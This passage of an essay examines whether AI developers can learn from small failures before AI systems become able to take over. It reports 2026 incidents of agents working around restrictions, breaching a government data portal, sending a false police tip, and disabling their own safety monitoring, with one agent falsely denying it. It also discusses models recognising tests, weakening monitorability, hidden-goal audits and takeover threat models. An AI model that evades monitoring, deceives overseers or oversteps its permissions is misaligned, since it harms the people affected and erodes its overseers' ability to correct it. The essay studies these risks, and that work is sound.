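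The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reach a similar conclusion from a different starting point in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, because organisations are slow to change and are most cautious where mistakes are dangerous. In their view, an AI system would have to prove itself in less important work long before anyone gave it control of something important. A system that misunderstood its instructions badly enough to cause a catastrophe would fail during that earlier work. Like Wildavsky, they trust resilience more than attempts to predict the danger.

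Two alignment researchers, quoted in a reader's comment on *Irretrievability*, argue for learning from experiments. Paul Christiano expects trial and error to teach researchers a lot about alignment. Sam Marks points out that AI systems may start trying to deceive people before they are good at it, which would give developers some chances to catch the deception and improve their methods.

### What is a first critical try?

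Carlsmith (2024), in *On first critical tries in AI alignment*, distinguishes several claims that people often conflate. Sipping from a new bottle of water is a critical try, because someone who was fatally poisoned could not learn from it, but poisoning is very unlikely. People also get some very difficult things right the first time, such as the Moon landing, which they practised for in safer conditions that were similar enough to the real ones. So the worry about AI has to be more specific, that developers cannot find safer conditions similar enough to teach them what they need to know.

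Carlsmith places the first critical try at the moment when AI systems become able to kill or disempower all humans. From then on, human survival depends on what the systems choose to do. He distinguishes four ways this situation could arise.

| Which AI systems could take over | What would have to happen | Could people avoid getting into this position? |
|---|---|---|
| one system alone | it tries | yes, if everyone else stays strong enough to resist it |
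| several that are able to coordinate | they all try, together | harder, because people may need some AI systems to restrain others |
| several acting separately over a short period | they make similar choices at about the same time | harder still, because cutting off communication would not be enough |
| several acting separately over a long period | they make similar choices over that period | easier than the short case, because people have time to notice and correct each one |

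The case in the third row resembles the two backup generators in one basement. Copies of the same model share faults, so one situation could trigger the same fault in all of them.

Carlsmith warns that people may not know when the first critical try is happening. Developers may think they can still recover from mistakes.

Both sides accept that developers can learn something from weaker systems and that some failure could be final, but they disagree about how much of the learning carries over. According to Lawfare's review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, one question they leave open is what happens before the first superhuman system. How much carries over could greatly change the chance of survival. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first system able to take over would have 100 serious faults if developers had learned nothing, and that each fault has an independent 5% chance of being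 fatal. The chance of survival would then be 0.6%. It would rise to 60% if experience with weaker systems removed 90 of the faults, and to 95% if it removed 99.

### Plenty of use, but of changing designs

The industries that learned well from experience had a lot of it, and AI developers have far more. OpenAI said in July 2025 that people were sending ChatGPT about 2.5 billion prompts a day, more than twice the total number of jet departures Boeing has counted since 1959. A fault that shows up once in a billion prompts would appear every day.

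But nearly all of this experience comes from systems that could not take over if they tried, and more of it would not add a trial under the conditions Yudkowsky is worried about. It is strong evidence about common faults in ordinary use, but weak evidence about whether a later system would make the rare choice to try to take over once it could.

AI developers also lack the stable designs that, in Downer's account, make an airliner's record a good guide to its successor. They replace their leading models within months, and the changes may be speeding up. *When AI builds itself*, by Claude's developer Anthropic, says the company is delegating a growing share of AI development to AI. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found in November 2026 that this help made Anthropic's models improve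 almost twice as fast.

Successive AI models have a lot in common, including much of their training, so some lessons must carry over. Developers can also correct every copy of a model at once, whereas an airline has to modify its aircraft one by one. But as with the 737 MAX, someone has to work out how much of the earlier version's safety record still applies, and with AI nobody can identify which parts of the model changed.

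### Reports of misbehaviour

Accidents made aircraft safer only when people investigated them and told everyone who flew the same type what they had found. AI companies have begun to do this. Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* reports that by 16 October 2026 OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehavior by its agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published the same month, describes unintended actions by Claude on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

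Many of these reports were late. Most of OpenAI's cases dated from May or June. In June one of its agents breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurer, but the government did not hear about it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. In July a Claude model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder, and the police complained that Anthropic had taken two months to detect and report it. When models change every few months, a report that takes four months may describe a model that the company has already replaced.

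The companies also decide what to publish, so the number of published cases does not show how common misbehaviour is. Pilots' voluntary reports have the same limitation, but aviation also has independent investigators and radar records.

Two incidents resemble the loss of Viking 1. ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) that two agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and that one of them then falsely denied it. OpenAI thought the cause might be harmless over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation. People found these small failures, but both affected the system that developers rely on to find other failures.

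Some learning now has to happen before release. Several of these incidents took place during tests or inside the companies, before any member of the public had used the system for that purpose. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) says in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that risks are emerging earlier, during development, and that progress has outpaced several of the practices for managing them. Releasing systems gradually to the public does little to control a risk that arises in the laboratory.

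### Tests that an AI system can recognise

Engineers have always struggled to make tests resemble real use. AI adds a new difficulty because the system may work out that it is being tested. In 96% of runs in one of AISI's pre-release tests, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

A model's suspicion that it is being tested could make a clean result much weaker evidence. Suppose a model behaves well in all of 1,000 test runs. By the 3/n rule, testers could be 95% confident that it misbehaves in less than 0.3% of such situations. If only the 40 runs in which it did not consider the possibility of a test are informative, the limit rises to 7.5%. This limit may be too pessimistic, since a model that suspects a test may behave exactly as it would otherwise, but testers cannot assume that. They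 may also be wrong to count all 40 runs as informative, because a model may not write down everything that affects its behaviour.

Volkswagen created a similar problem on purpose. It programmed diesel cars to recognise emissions tests and fully limit their pollution only during them, which researchers exposed by measuring exhaust on ordinary roads. AI developers can likewise monitor their systems in real use, often by having another AI model review an agent's actions and written reasoning. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) tracks the properties of AI systems that make this monitoring possible and finds that many are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

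METR's October 2026 review of an Anthropic risk report shows why the absence of a catastrophe is weak evidence that safeguards work. Anthropic had claimed that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause such harm, not because of safeguards or alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

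If METR is right, the risk so far has been low mainly because models have limited capabilities, so developers' good record is like that of the lunar quarantine, which had nothing dangerous to contain. As models become more capable, developers will have to rely on safeguards that have hardly been tested in practice.

### Do small failures lead to useful fixes?

Small failures have already led to changes. In August 2026 AISI reported that agents in one of its cybersecurity tests had taken sustained action against real people. It paused its most dangerous cyber tests, restricted internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran and reconsidered how it designed them. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that it could resume most of its work by 1 October. Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations after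 its own incidents. Both organisations acted before a disaster, unlike the people who received the warnings before Challenger and Three Mile Island.

Mowshowitz (2026), a critic of the AI companies, accepts in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, apart from the economic and social effects. But he doubts that careful operation will be enough for superintelligence.

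The best reason to doubt that developers can learn from small failures is that a capable system with the wrong goals might behave well until it could escape or take over. Yudkowsky compares this with trusting someone with a billion dollars because they were honest with ten. A dishonest person may leave the ten dollars alone because only the larger sum is worth stealing. *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom* includes a reader's summary that applies the argument to tests: future AI systems will probably know whether they could escape or take over, and one that knows it would fail may not try.

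If so, a thousand uneventful days are no evidence that a system is well aligned rather than waiting to misbehave, because both would look the same. The incidents of 2026 show that today's agents often misbehave in ways people can detect, as Marks predicted. Fixing those faults should make accidents rarer, but it provides little evidence about a system skilled enough to avoid detection.

Developers can get some evidence by planting a fault and seeing whether anyone finds it, much as NASA could have tested its quarantine with harmless microbes. Marks and colleagues did this at Anthropic in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), training a model to pursue a hidden goal and asking four teams to discover it. Three teams succeeded. The team that failed could only use the model as a customer would, without access to its internal workings or training data. This is encouraging, but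 a superintelligence might hide a goal much better than a model that researchers had trained to have one, so people still have to judge whether the real case will be harder.

### Amodei's waiting period

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants to give people more time to study each new system. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he proposes laws that would limit the speed of development and require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators working inside the companies. He rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, because he believes people can build AI safely and authoritarian states must not build it first. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe safe AI was impossible.

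His speed limit would make a company wait 60 to 90 days after training a new leading model before using it to improve later ones. He calls this "a control rod", after the rods that slow a nuclear reaction. The wait is meant to prevent a loop in which each model immediately helps to build a better one, faster and faster, until nobody can control it.

Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. It has also delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, to January 2027, mainly to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). Amodei considers six weeks substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The Straits Times reports that the extra time has helped staff find and fix more than 18,000 security problems.

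The waiting period would slow progress only a little. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used a model by the AI Futures Project and found that a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delays are this small because researchers carry on with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. In September, Amodei had written of the benefits of gaining an extra year or two. Häggström had earlier compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he now thinks Amodei is offering to slow down to 85 km/h when he should stop.

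A short wait could still be worthwhile if people learn quickly from a finished system, and Bostrom's advice to hurry and then pause also depends on this. But even at the fastest rate in Bostrom's scenarios, where the risk falls by 70% a year, waiting 14 days would remove less than 5% of the risk. Waiting 60 to 90 days would remove 18% to 26%.

Past detection times also suggest that 14 days is too short. Anthropic took two months to detect and report the false police tip, and a similar fault could go unnoticed until long after the new model had begun helping to build the next one. The longer wait is closer to the time past investigations have taken. The Comet's investigators needed about eleven weeks to produce the decisive crack, and they already knew that something was badly wrong.

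How the wait ends matters as much as how long it lasts. In a July 2026 interview with Robert Wiblin, the philosopher Toby Ord said he prefers a moratorium on superintelligence to a pause. Development resumes automatically after a pause, whereas a moratorium lasts until society decides there is a compelling case for ending it. He admits that a moratorium could backfire, for example if computing power accumulated and many developers stood ready to race when it ended. Amodei's 14-day wait is a pause, since it ends on a fixed date regardless of what people have found. The training delay is closer to what Ord wants, because Anthropic has promised to extend it if progress on safety is unsatisfactory, but Anthropic itself would decide whether progress was satisfactory.
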